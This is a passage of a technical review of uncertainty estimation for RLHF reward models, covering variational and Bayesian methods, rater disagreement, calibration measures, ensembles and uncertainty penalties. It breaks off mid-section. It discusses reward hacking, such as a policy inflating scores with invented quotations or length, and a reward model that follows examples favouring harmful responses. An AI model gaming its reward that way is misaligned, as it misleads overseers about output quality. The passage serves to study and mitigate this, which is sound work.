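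Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and a hand twirling a pen. Each task had 60 comparisons, labeled using a known reward function with some random noise. They report that the method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the alternatives. It also ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five and over 40 times as fast as Markov chain Monte Carlo. With labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences among the annotators, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's language models.

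A subspace can leave out the uncertainty that matters. In the quotation example, every training step moves *a* and *b* by equal amounts, because every difference d is (1, 1). A subspace built from that path contains only this direction. It leaves out the direction in which *a* rises as *b* falls, where all the uncertainty about invented quotations lies. The estimated uncertainty of an invented quotation would be 0.05, half that of a genuine one. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which don't depend on the training path. Enough random directions did as well as the path-based ones or better.

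### Variational methods: learning the distribution during training

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty after training. In variational inference, the developer instead chooses a family of distributions and trains the model to output the member of that family closest to the posterior. The training loss has two parts:

loss = −(average log-likelihood under the distribution) + weight × KL(distribution ‖ prior)

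The first part favors distributions that explain the choices, and the second keeps them near the prior. Without the second part, training would tend to shrink the distribution toward a single point, because random variation in the scores makes the observed choices harder to predict on average.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, apply this idea to the probability p that people prefer response A to response B. Their variational in-context reward model reads N example comparisons in its prompt, along with the responses it has to judge. For each response it outputs two numbers, a utility u and a confidence c. These determine a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with

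mean μ = σ(u(A) − u(B))

concentration τ = 1 + softplus(c(A)) + softplus(c(B))

where softplus(c) = log(1 + eᶜ) keeps each term positive. The mean is the usual Bradley–Terry prediction. The concentration determines how tightly the distribution gathers around it. With a mean of 73%, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and a concentration of 30 gives 8.

A developer can change the objective without retraining by changing the examples in the prompt. For instance, they could in principle add a few comparisons that penalize invented quotations. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2% with no examples. But when the examples favored harmful or dishonest responses, the model also followed them, on up to 89% of new pairs.

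Hong and colleagues also reversed the preferences in a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. The two fractions differed by an average of 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. In a separate test with 32 examples, adding the KL term, which pulls toward the prior, reduced the gap from 0.25 to 0.10. These tests use only the predicted choice, so they don't check whether the concentration is lower when the model is wrong.

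The theory gives a reason to doubt that it would be. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a uniform prior and a KL weight of λ/N, the loss is lowest at

τ = 2 + N/λ

Here λ is a constant that the developer sets, not the prior precision. With λ = 1 and N = 1, τ is 3 and μ is 2/3, which is the exact Bayesian answer after one observed choice. They mostly use λ = 0.1, and with 8 examples that makes τ 82, as if people had made the same choice 80 times. The best concentration depends only on N and λ, not on how much training data resembled the pair or whether the examples are relevant to it. For pairs on which people split 60–40, the same calculation gives a mean of about 60% and, again, a concentration of 82. A trained network won't reach this optimum exactly, so its confidence may still vary in informative ways, but the loss doesn't train it to do so.

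The Bayesian Non-Negative Reward Model, which Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, changes the final layer of the reward model. The backbone converts each response into the strengths of 1,024 factors, and the reward is

r = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s₁₀₂₄v₁₀₂₄

where s is the strength of a factor in this response and v is its weight, shared by all responses. Both must be zero or more. Each has a Gamma prior, which is meant to keep most factors near zero, and the model learns a Weibull distribution for each, a family that suits positive quantities and is easy to sample during training. Duan and colleagues intend the distributions of the strengths to capture ambiguity in the preferences, and those of the weights to capture the model's limited evidence.

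The design improved accuracy and added little training time. With 40,000 comparisons and a backbone of 2 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74.2%, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. The gain was much smaller for a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose score on the RewardBench test rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. Training a model of that size took 11.86 hours instead of 11.70.

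It also relied less on length. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between a response's length and its score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Duan and colleagues credit the pressure toward few factors, which can drive a misleading factor's weight to zero. But that pressure doesn't always favor the right factors. In the quotation example, a single factor that responds to quotation marks explains every training comparison, so nothing pushes the model to add a second one that checks the quotations against the article.

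They also trained a policy against the new reward model and had two experts compare its responses with those of the original policy on 50 prompts. The trained policy won 51% of the comparisons and lost 31%. Because the original policy had no such training, the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the Bayesian layer.

All these results measure the quality of the scores, which the sparse, non-negative factors could improve even if the learned distributions were poor indicators of error. The distributions may be too narrow, because Duan and colleagues multiply the KL terms by 0.00001, whereas the standard variational loss would give a weight of 1 to the term for each response's factor strengths. Such a small weight does little to stop training from shrinking the distributions. The method also treats the backbone as certain and the factor strengths and weights as independent of each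 other, so it can't represent cases where the comparisons determine only some combination of the strengths and weights.

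## Can a reward model separate its own ignorance from disagreement among people?

Suppose 1,000 raters compare a brief summary of a news article with a detailed one, and 500 choose each. The estimated preference is 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. On the reward scale, the estimated difference between the summaries is 0 ± 0.06. The models in an ensemble trained on these choices would rightly give similar estimates, because there is little doubt about how the raters split, but the developer still wouldn't know which summary the assistant should write.

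If only four raters had split two and two, the estimate would also be 50%, but with a standard error of 25 points. An ensemble can in principle distinguish the two cases. If member k predicts that a rater will choose the brief summary with probability p_k, and p̄ is the average prediction, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of the p_k

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next rater's choice. The first term on the right is the part due to the variation among raters that the members predict, and the second is the part due to differences between the members' predictions. If five members all predict 50%, the total is 0.25, all from the first term. If they predict 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the total is still 0.25, but about half of it comes from the second term.

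The calculation depends on the accuracy of the members' probabilities. If no member can distinguish an invented quotation from a genuine one, all five will predict 50% for two summaries that are otherwise identical. The formula will then indicate that readers are evenly split, even though they may all prefer the summary with the genuine quotation.

### Learning a distribution from ratings

Some reward models represent variation in people's judgments by giving each response a distribution of rewards. *RewardUQ* classifies models that output a mean and a variance as estimating aleatoric uncertainty, and ensembles and Laplace methods as estimating epistemic uncertainty.

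Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train a model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness. They use ratings instead of comparisons. Apart from a constant, the loss for a rating R is

(R − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

A larger σ reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term. If half the readers rate the brief summary 8 out of ten and half rate it 2, the loss is lowest at μ = 5 and σ = 3. More ratings make the estimate of σ more precise but do not lower it. If a dataset records only the average rating of 5, the information about the split is lost before training begins.

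Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score at random from the distribution and minimizing its squared distance from the rating. On average this loss equals (μ − R)² + σ², so minimizing it pushes σ toward zero even when people disagree. With one starting model, it gave a RewardBench score of 92.9%, against 91.7% for the likelihood loss, but the likelihood version was better at quantifying uncertainty.

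They interpret σ² as aleatoric uncertainty and the gaps between three such models as epistemic uncertainty. Both measures rose when they tested the models on arithmetic, which they chose as unfamiliar material. They acknowledge that the two sources of uncertainty are usually hard to distinguish. One reason is that σ is a learned output, so its value on unfamiliar inputs is an extrapolation. Even on familiar inputs, the best-fitting σ² is the average squared distance between the ratings and μ, which includes any error in μ.

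A normal distribution also describes the two camps of readers badly. With μ = 5 and σ = 3, it puts about half its probability between 3 and 7, where nobody gave a rating. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids this by predicting a series of quantiles. For the quantile at level t, the loss of a prediction q is

t(R − q) if R ≥ q, and (1 − t)(q − R) if R < q

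At t = 0.1, overestimating a rating by a point adds nine times as much to the loss as underestimating it by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when 10% of ratings fall below q. For the brief summary, every quantile below the median is 2 and every quantile above it is 8, so the quantiles show both groups of ratings.

Dorka computes an overall reward by adding the attributes' quantiles at each level, using weights that depend on the prompt. This is exact only if the attributes' ratings rise and fall together. Suppose half the readers give a summary 8 for clarity and 2 for completeness, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every reader's overall score is 5, but the combined quantiles are 2 and 8, which wrongly implies that readers disagree about the overall score.

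Dorka's model scored 91.2% on RewardBench, compared with 90.8% for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts point scores. RewardBench uses only a single score for each response, so it does not test the distributions that Dorka's model predicts. Dorka says the method models aleatoric uncertainty.

### Hidden context

Most preference data consist of comparisons, which contain less information about spread than ratings do. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. It could be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, the date, or a lapse of attention.

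Their main theorem is that ordinary Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, learns rewards that rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of winning a comparison with another response. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

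Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking is correct, however, if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as when raters are equally careless about all of them.

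Their remedy is to learn a distribution for each response, so that training minimizes

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

when a person prefers A to B. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its value is the probability that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's. A 60–40 split requires the fraction to be about 0.25, which could be a difference of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 with 10. For a 50–50 split the means are equal and any σ fits, so the 1,000 raters' choices between two summaries cannot determine the spread.

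Comparing a response with many others can help reveal disagreement among raters. A response that half the raters love and half hate wins about half the time against both weak and strong alternatives, whereas a mediocre one beats the weak and loses to the strong. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equaled its number. From 0.8 up, a hidden variable made it either zero or twice the number, with equal probability. Their model correctly gave wide distributions to the alternatives above 0.8. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, which ranks alternatives by how often they win. This put alternative 0.7, which wins about 80% of its comparisons, above alternative 0.9, which wins only half despite its higher average utility of 0.9.

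They then used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion. To measure hidden context, they computed r², the share of the total variation in reward that comes from differences between the responses' mean rewards. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version, which outputs probabilities for a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data is informative, but a given r² has no fixed meaning, since 0.53 came from the combined data in the first version and from the harmlessness data alone in the second.

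The conflict between the criteria matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The second version did so on 32.1% when responses were ranked by the mean of their score distributions, and on 13.4% when they were ranked by the first percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with both methods, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks must come from the spread of the distributions, which was evidently wide for answers that were both helpful and harmful. These results cover only reward scores, and no policy was trained on them.

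Siththaranjan and colleagues do not intend the spread to represent limited data. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, want one measure to respond to both kinds of uncertainty. They also learn μ and σ from comparisons, with a loss that averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the two distributions, but they define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses. For two distributions with the same σ, the overlap is

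exp( −(μ_A − μ_B)² / (8σ²) )

or 0.61 if the means are 2σ apart and 0.14 if they are 4σ apart.

Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. Their uncertainty measure rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data. The standard deviation of a five-member ensemble showed neither pattern. But a developer cannot tell from a high value whether to collect more data or to find out why people disagree. Reversing labels at random also pulls the mean rewards together, which increases the overlap they measure even if σ stays the same, so the rise may have little to do with the learned variance. With σ fixed, an extreme score overlaps less with the others, so an error that greatly inflates a response's reward can make the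 response look more certain.

### Raters who differ in reliability

Information about the raters can turn some hidden context into an input. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward function but that some people apply it more reliably:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s(x) × (r(A) − r(B)) )

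In this formula, σ is the Bradley–Terry function again, x describes the rater, and s(x) is the rater's reliability. If the rewards differ by 1, a rater with s = 2 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and a rater with s = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. Only the product of reliability and reward difference affects the choices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore fix part of the reliability function in advance to set the scale.

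Their confidence intervals for the reward also account for uncertainty in the reliability estimates, and they shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink this way, provided there is one shared reward to estimate. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators in 75 countries. Estimated reliability was higher for people somewhat familiar with language models (a coefficient of 0.203) and for those aged 55 to 64 (0.283), relative to baseline groups.

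Those coefficients could also reflect differences in taste. The model cannot represent two groups who want different things, so a group whose preferences differ from the shared reward gets a low s. If x identified which of the 1,000 raters like detail, half would need a positive s and half a negative one. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative s as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. Without that information in x, the estimated difference would be close to zero, and its interval would narrow as more raters took part.

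### What the choices alone can identify

Even with unlimited data, the 500–500 split has at least three possible explanations. Every rater may be choosing at random. Half may always prefer brief summaries and the other half detailed ones. Or nobody may have a preference, but the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

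Score a choice of the brief summary as +1 and the detailed one as −1, and let m be the average. Let N be the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it, and assume that people split those answers evenly when forced to choose. Let D be lasting disagreement, the variance among raters in the average answer each would give if asked many times. Every combination that satisfies

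N ≤ 1 − |m| and D ≤ 1 − N − m²

produces exactly the same data. For a 60–40 split, m is 0.2, so D could be anything from 0 to 0.96 and N anything from 0 to 0.8. More labels do not narrow these ranges. The same limit applies to the spread that Siththaranjan and colleagues learn, since the hidden variable in their synthetic test could be a rater's stable taste or a fresh coin toss for each comparison.

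Asking the same rater twice reveals D:

D = 2 × (disagreement between different raters − disagreement between one rater's two answers)

If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50% and D is 0. If raters form two firm camps, the rates are 50% and 0%, and D is 1. Raters who have no preference but must choose also produce rates of 50% and 50%, so distinguishing them from the first group also requires a "neither" option. The formula assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's stable views. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will make D too large.

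Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. With 512 anonymous labels per question and at most 64 answers of each additional kind, only the combination of repeats and a "neither" option reliably identified all three cases. Their formal guarantee requires far more data. If a question's D and N are each 0.1 from its classification thresholds, 95% confidence takes about 61,000 ordinary labels and 15,000 repeated pairs. Standard training data often don't even record how large the split is. Hahami and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training reduces preferences of 51% and 99% to the same label.

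How a developer should handle annotator disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators choose randomly, the developer should average their choices. If they fall into two firm camps, the developer should personalize the model, and if they have no preference, the developer should ask a better question. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines a penalty on annotator disagreement with one on ensemble disagreement, but the annotator penalty doesn't distinguish random choices from firm camps.

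A high D means that the model's inputs lack some stable fact about the raters that predicts their choices, which is evidence that the objective is incomplete. D does not identify that fact, so raters may hold different values or may have read the instructions differently. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who found that disagreement in real preference datasets often reflects underspecified tasks, response style or refusals rather than labeling mistakes. If a developer adds each reader's preferred length as an input and the readers then fall into two nearly unanimous groups, the missing fact was probably their length preference. The assistant can then write for each reader, but a newspaper that prints one summary for everyone still has to decide whose preference counts.

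Agreement among raters is weaker evidence that no information is missing. Before the newspaper corrected its article, every rater might have preferred a summary that repeated the error, in which case D would have been zero.

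## Do the estimates show where a reward model is wrong?

A developer who plans to act on an uncertainty estimate needs it to be high for the responses that the reward model misjudges and low for the rest. It is easier to check whether the model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on average, but a reward model can pass that check with uncertainty estimates that are useless for finding errors. A simpler alternative to these estimates is the gap between two responses' scores, which measures how confident a reward model is in its choice between them and requires no ensemble or posterior.

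### What calibration leaves out

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, which here means the probability that the model gives to the response it favors, and compute

ECE = Σ (bin's share of all predictions) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

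Suppose a reward model predicts readers' choices for 100 pairs of summaries:

| Pairs in the bin | Average confidence | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 22 | 55% | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points |
| 30 | 95% | 24 | 80% | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points |

The ECE is 6 percentage points, and most of it comes from the pairs on which the model is nearly certain.

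A reward model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models that grade individual steps of an answer, notes that a predictor can get an ECE of zero by always returning the average for the whole dataset. The model in the table is right on 67 of the 100 pairs. If it gave every pair a confidence of 67%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the 33 wrong predictions.

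Averaging within a bin can also hide large errors. Suppose the model predicts 70% for 200 pairs, and readers choose the summary it favors 90% of the time on half of them and 50% of the time on the other half. The bin is perfectly calibrated, yet every prediction in it is off by 20 points. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be high for all 200 pairs. ECE can't test whether it is, because its formula doesn't include that estimate.

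The answer also depends on what counts as an error. If readers split evenly on a pair and the dataset records one reader's choice, even a perfect reward model will disagree with the record half the time. Such a disagreement is a label error, and confidence near 50% is a good warning of it. A probability error is a predicted probability far from the true share of readers who prefer a response, like the 20-point errors above. Epistemic uncertainty should track probability errors, because those are the errors more data could correct.

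### An early test against known probabilities

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured probability errors directly. They built an ensemble of reward models that compared summaries of Reddit posts. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own randomly initialized output layer and its own bootstrapped data, in which every comparison counted either twice or not at all.

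Like Gao and colleagues, Gleave and Irving used a reward model as an oracle in place of human judges. They trained the oracle on the full set of about 93,000 human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They labeled the ensemble's training data by sampling choices from those probabilities. They could then measure the ensemble's error on each pair as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

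They used the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities as the uncertainty estimate. Its rank correlation with the error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. They calculated that the variance explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. Yet when they trained the same kind of model on human choices, its predicted probabilities were well calibrated.

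The variance did not help them choose training data either. Their algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random, requested the human label for the one with the highest variance, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on those labels were no more accurate than ones trained on 4,096 random comparisons. Choosing the comparisons on which the model's predicted probability was closest to 50% did no better. Gleave and Irving suspect that people disagree on many of those comparisons, so the labels are mostly noise. They attribute the variance's poor performance to the members sharing a pretrained model, which left the members too similar.

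These were small models on a single task. The main one had 417 million parameters and, even with the full dataset, agreed with the human labels on only about 62% of test comparisons. But the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of data selection with newer language models, suggests that random choice is still a strong baseline.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compares more methods on more data and introduces two measures that do take the uncertainty estimate into account. Both start from an interval around each response's score. The intervals for responses A and B give an upper bound on the probability that people prefer A:

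upper bound = σ(top of A's interval − bottom of B's interval)

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts these upper bounds into bins and counts only violations. If the bounds in a bin average 80% and people prefer A 85% of the time, the bin adds 5 percentage points, weighted by its share of the predictions. If people prefer A 75% of the time, it adds nothing. Lower bounds give the same result, because a lower bound for A over B is one minus the upper bound for B over A. EBCE also has a loophole, because very wide intervals are never violated and so get a perfect score of zero.

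The other measure, the ranking score, penalizes such vagueness. It treats a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With W for the model's accuracy, CT for the share of all comparisons on which it is confident and right, and CF for the share on which it is confident and wrong, the score is

CT / (W + α(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + αW)

The constant α sets the balance between confidence and accuracy, and *RewardUQ* uses 0.2. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 400 of them confidently, and gets the other 200 wrong, 20 of them confidently. Its ranking score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.02/0.36, or 0.42.

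If the same model assigns zero uncertainty to every response, all its predictions count as confident, and its ranking score is 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36, or 0.40. The useful uncertainty estimate gains only 0.02 over no estimate, so a high ranking score may mostly reflect accuracy. If the model instead assigns the same nonzero uncertainty to every response, a prediction counts as confident whenever the gap between the two responses' scores exceeds a fixed threshold. Using the score gap alone can therefore raise the ranking score, but *RewardUQ* did not include this among its methods.

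The four methods were an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, Skywork, with 77,000, and the Tulu 3 mixture, with 273,000. They started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout take more compute to run, so the researchers tested those only up to 4 billion parameters. They chose the settings with the highest ranking score on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, among those with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01. They ran the final test on RewardBench.

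The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. With a general-purpose Qwen3 backbone, both did worse than adapters and dropout. Starting from a Skywork reward model improved accuracy and raised the share of confident, correct predictions. Larger models also scored higher, but with diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since confident errors declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased.

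The methods differed much less in calibration. *RewardUQ*'s project page reports an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04 in every configuration. The ensemble of heads on the largest Qwen3 model had the worst EBCE, perhaps because it overfitted. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

Some of the differences in ranking score may come from the width of the intervals. *RewardUQ* set the intervals at the score plus or minus 2 times the uncertainty for the heads and dropout, but 0.5 times for the Bayesian head, and this multiple helps determine which predictions count as confident. The study left out policy optimization to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. The results therefore describe errors on a fixed benchmark, and the responses that optimization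 finds may be quite different.

Other comparisons haven't settled how the methods rank. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested how well several methods pick out the responses whose ratings a reward model can predict accurately. Dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals (whose widths are set using held-out data) generally did better than random selection, but their performance varied across datasets and measures. On simulated control tasks, Zhou and Biyik got the lowest calibration errors from their subspace method and from Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer.

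### The score gap as a rival

The score gap is a good guide to a reward model's accuracy. *CAMEL* (2026) used the gap between the log-probabilities that a language model gives to its two possible verdicts. Accuracy rose steadily with this gap for six base models from different developers, and the errors were concentrated where the gap was small.

A single model can also be well calibrated. The reward model in *WildReward* (2026) had an ECE of 2.76% on part of RM-Bench after its developers used half the data to fit two constants for rescaling the score gap. Such rescaling changes the confidence for each pair but not the order of the pairs, so it can improve calibration without making errors easier to find. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), ECE on RewardBench fell from 26.7% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter language model to 5.2% for the best trained version,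 while accuracy rose from 70% to 91%.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) make the most direct comparison with ensemble disagreement in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They trained five preference models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the probability that one response is better than another. Each model was trained on about 10,000 comparisons from a separate set of prompts, which should make the models more diverse than different random seeds alone would. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the oracle that supplied all the labels.

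On 37,614 held-out comparisons, disagreement within the ensemble helped identify errors. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest. A simpler measure, how close the ensemble's average prediction was to 50%, did better than the variance. The table compares both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of disagreement. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

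| Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Error rate in the most uncertain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction's closeness to 50% | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Variance among members | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.654 | 39.7% |
| All comparisons, for reference | 0.5 | 24.3% |

The winning measure uses the average of five models, so this isn't quite a test of one model's confidence. A single member would probably have come close, since individual members agreed with the oracle on 74.1–75.2% of comparisons and their average agreed on 75.7%. The measure also doesn't use the members' disagreement, which weakens the case for training an ensemble just to measure it.

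Part of its lead comes from how errors are defined. An error is a disagreement with the single label the oracle gave each held-out comparison, so predictions near 50% should be wrong about half the time. The 47.5% error rate is what good calibration would produce, and it doesn't show whether the ensemble's probabilities for those pairs were wrong or the pairs really were close.

Some of the variance's success also comes from the score gap. Suppose the members' score gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every pair. If the average gap is 0, increasing it by one standard deviation raises the predicted probability by about 12 points, but if the average gap is 3, the same increase raises it by only about 2. The variance of the probabilities is higher for close pairs even when the members' scores are equally uncertain. A fairer test would take pairs with the same average prediction and check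 whether the ones with more disagreement have larger probability errors.

Results from other areas of machine learning are mixed. *probly* (2026) tested uncertainty estimates as a way to choose training data. On tables of data, no method did better than choosing the examples on which an ordinary model's top two predictions were closest. An ensemble did better on a set of small images, but mainly because it was a more accurate predictor to begin with. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) is more favorable to ensembles. It trained a second network to predict a classifier's errors, to test whether the classifier's own confidence left out information about them. On photographs of different car models, a single classifier's confidence left out a good deal, while a five-member ensemble's left out little. The ensemble's confidence came from its members' combined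 prediction, so the result doesn't show that disagreement among them is what helped.

### Responses found by optimization

The score gap between two responses is a better guide to a reward model's errors on a fixed set of comparisons than during optimization. Optimization favors high-scoring responses, and a response with an undeserved high score has a large gap over its rivals. Suppose training leads the assistant to fill a summary with invented quotations, and the reward model gives that summary a 5 and an honest one a 2. The gap of 3 implies 95% confidence in the wrong choice. A more successful hack makes a single model appear more confident, but the members of an ensemble can still disagree about the hacked response's score.

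*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test of best-of-n selection in which the score gap did badly. A language model judge scored candidate responses to 500 prompts, and the researchers could send a quarter of the prompts to a better evaluator. Sending those with the smallest gaps captured only 5% of the gain available from the best possible choice of prompts. When they asked the judge to state an interval around each score and sent the prompts with the widest intervals, they captured 26%. Scoring the same responses repeatedly and measuring the variation worked about as well. The score gap may have done badly partly because responses with similar scores are often almost equally good, so picking the wrong one loses little.

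Averaging an ensemble's scores can improve selection even when penalizing disagreement does not. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised this to 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using five evaluators instead of one improved the result by 2.8 percentage points on average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little chance of detecting a benefit from the penalty.

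Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used uncertainty estimates while training a policy. Their reward model predicts the score difference between two responses, and a Gaussian-process layer adds an uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data, so the method needs only one model. They sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger and slower judge. On RM-Bench, sending 44% of the pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9% when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty, and to 77.1% when the same number were chosen at random. Evidently, the pairs chosen by uncertainty included ones that the reward model got wrong and on which the judge could do better.

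The advantage was smaller when Xu and colleagues trained policies on the combined scores. At each of three budgets, the policy scored 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points higher on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, when uncertain pairs were sent to the judge instead of random ones. Two of the three policies trained with random pairs did worse than a policy trained without the judge, so differences this small may be partly noise. Xu and colleagues did not try sending the judge the pairs with the smallest score gaps, so it is unclear whether the Gaussian-process layer was necessary.

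Formenti and colleagues trained two policies with the uncertainty estimate as the objective. One policy writes a response, and the second sees it and writes an alternative that will make the ensemble disagree about which is better. The first learns to write responses that make this difficult. Average variance on new prompts rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139. The researchers then had the oracle judge each of 1,600 pairs 11 times, which largely separates real errors from close calls.

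A pair was flagged if its variance across the ensemble would have put it in the top tenth before training. Among pairs from the trained policies, the ensemble's preference was wrong for 29.7% of the flagged pairs and about 14% of the unflagged ones. The flagged pairs contained 49% of all the errors. Most of those errors were clear, with the oracle choosing the other response more than 80% of the time. Disagreement within the ensemble therefore still helped identify errors under optimization, although about 70% of the flagged pairs were false alarms and about half the errors went unflagged.

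The measure that had performed best on the fixed comparisons would have been useless as a target here, because the second policy could have brought the average prediction to exactly 50% by copying the first policy's response, which would have taught the developer nothing. Variance doesn't reward copying, because all the ensemble members predict 50% for identical responses, so the variance is zero.

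These policies were trained to find disagreement, but a policy is ordinarily trained to maximize reward. It can then exploit an error that all the members share as easily as one they disagree about. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. If every member overrates a summary by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the summary were 2 points better and every member had rated it correctly.

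## Does penalizing uncertain rewards reduce reward hacking?

Uncertainty estimates can flag some of a reward model's errors, but reinforcement learning produces too many flagged responses for a developer to check by hand. Most methods therefore automatically lower a response's reward when its score is uncertain. This approach, called pessimism, aims to reduce how much the policy gains from the reward model's errors.

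### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores for a response into one reward:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_K

variance penalty: mean − λ × variance

Here λ is the weight on the variance, not the price of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues divide the variance by K instead of K − 1, and the figures below do the same. Suppose five members score two responses:

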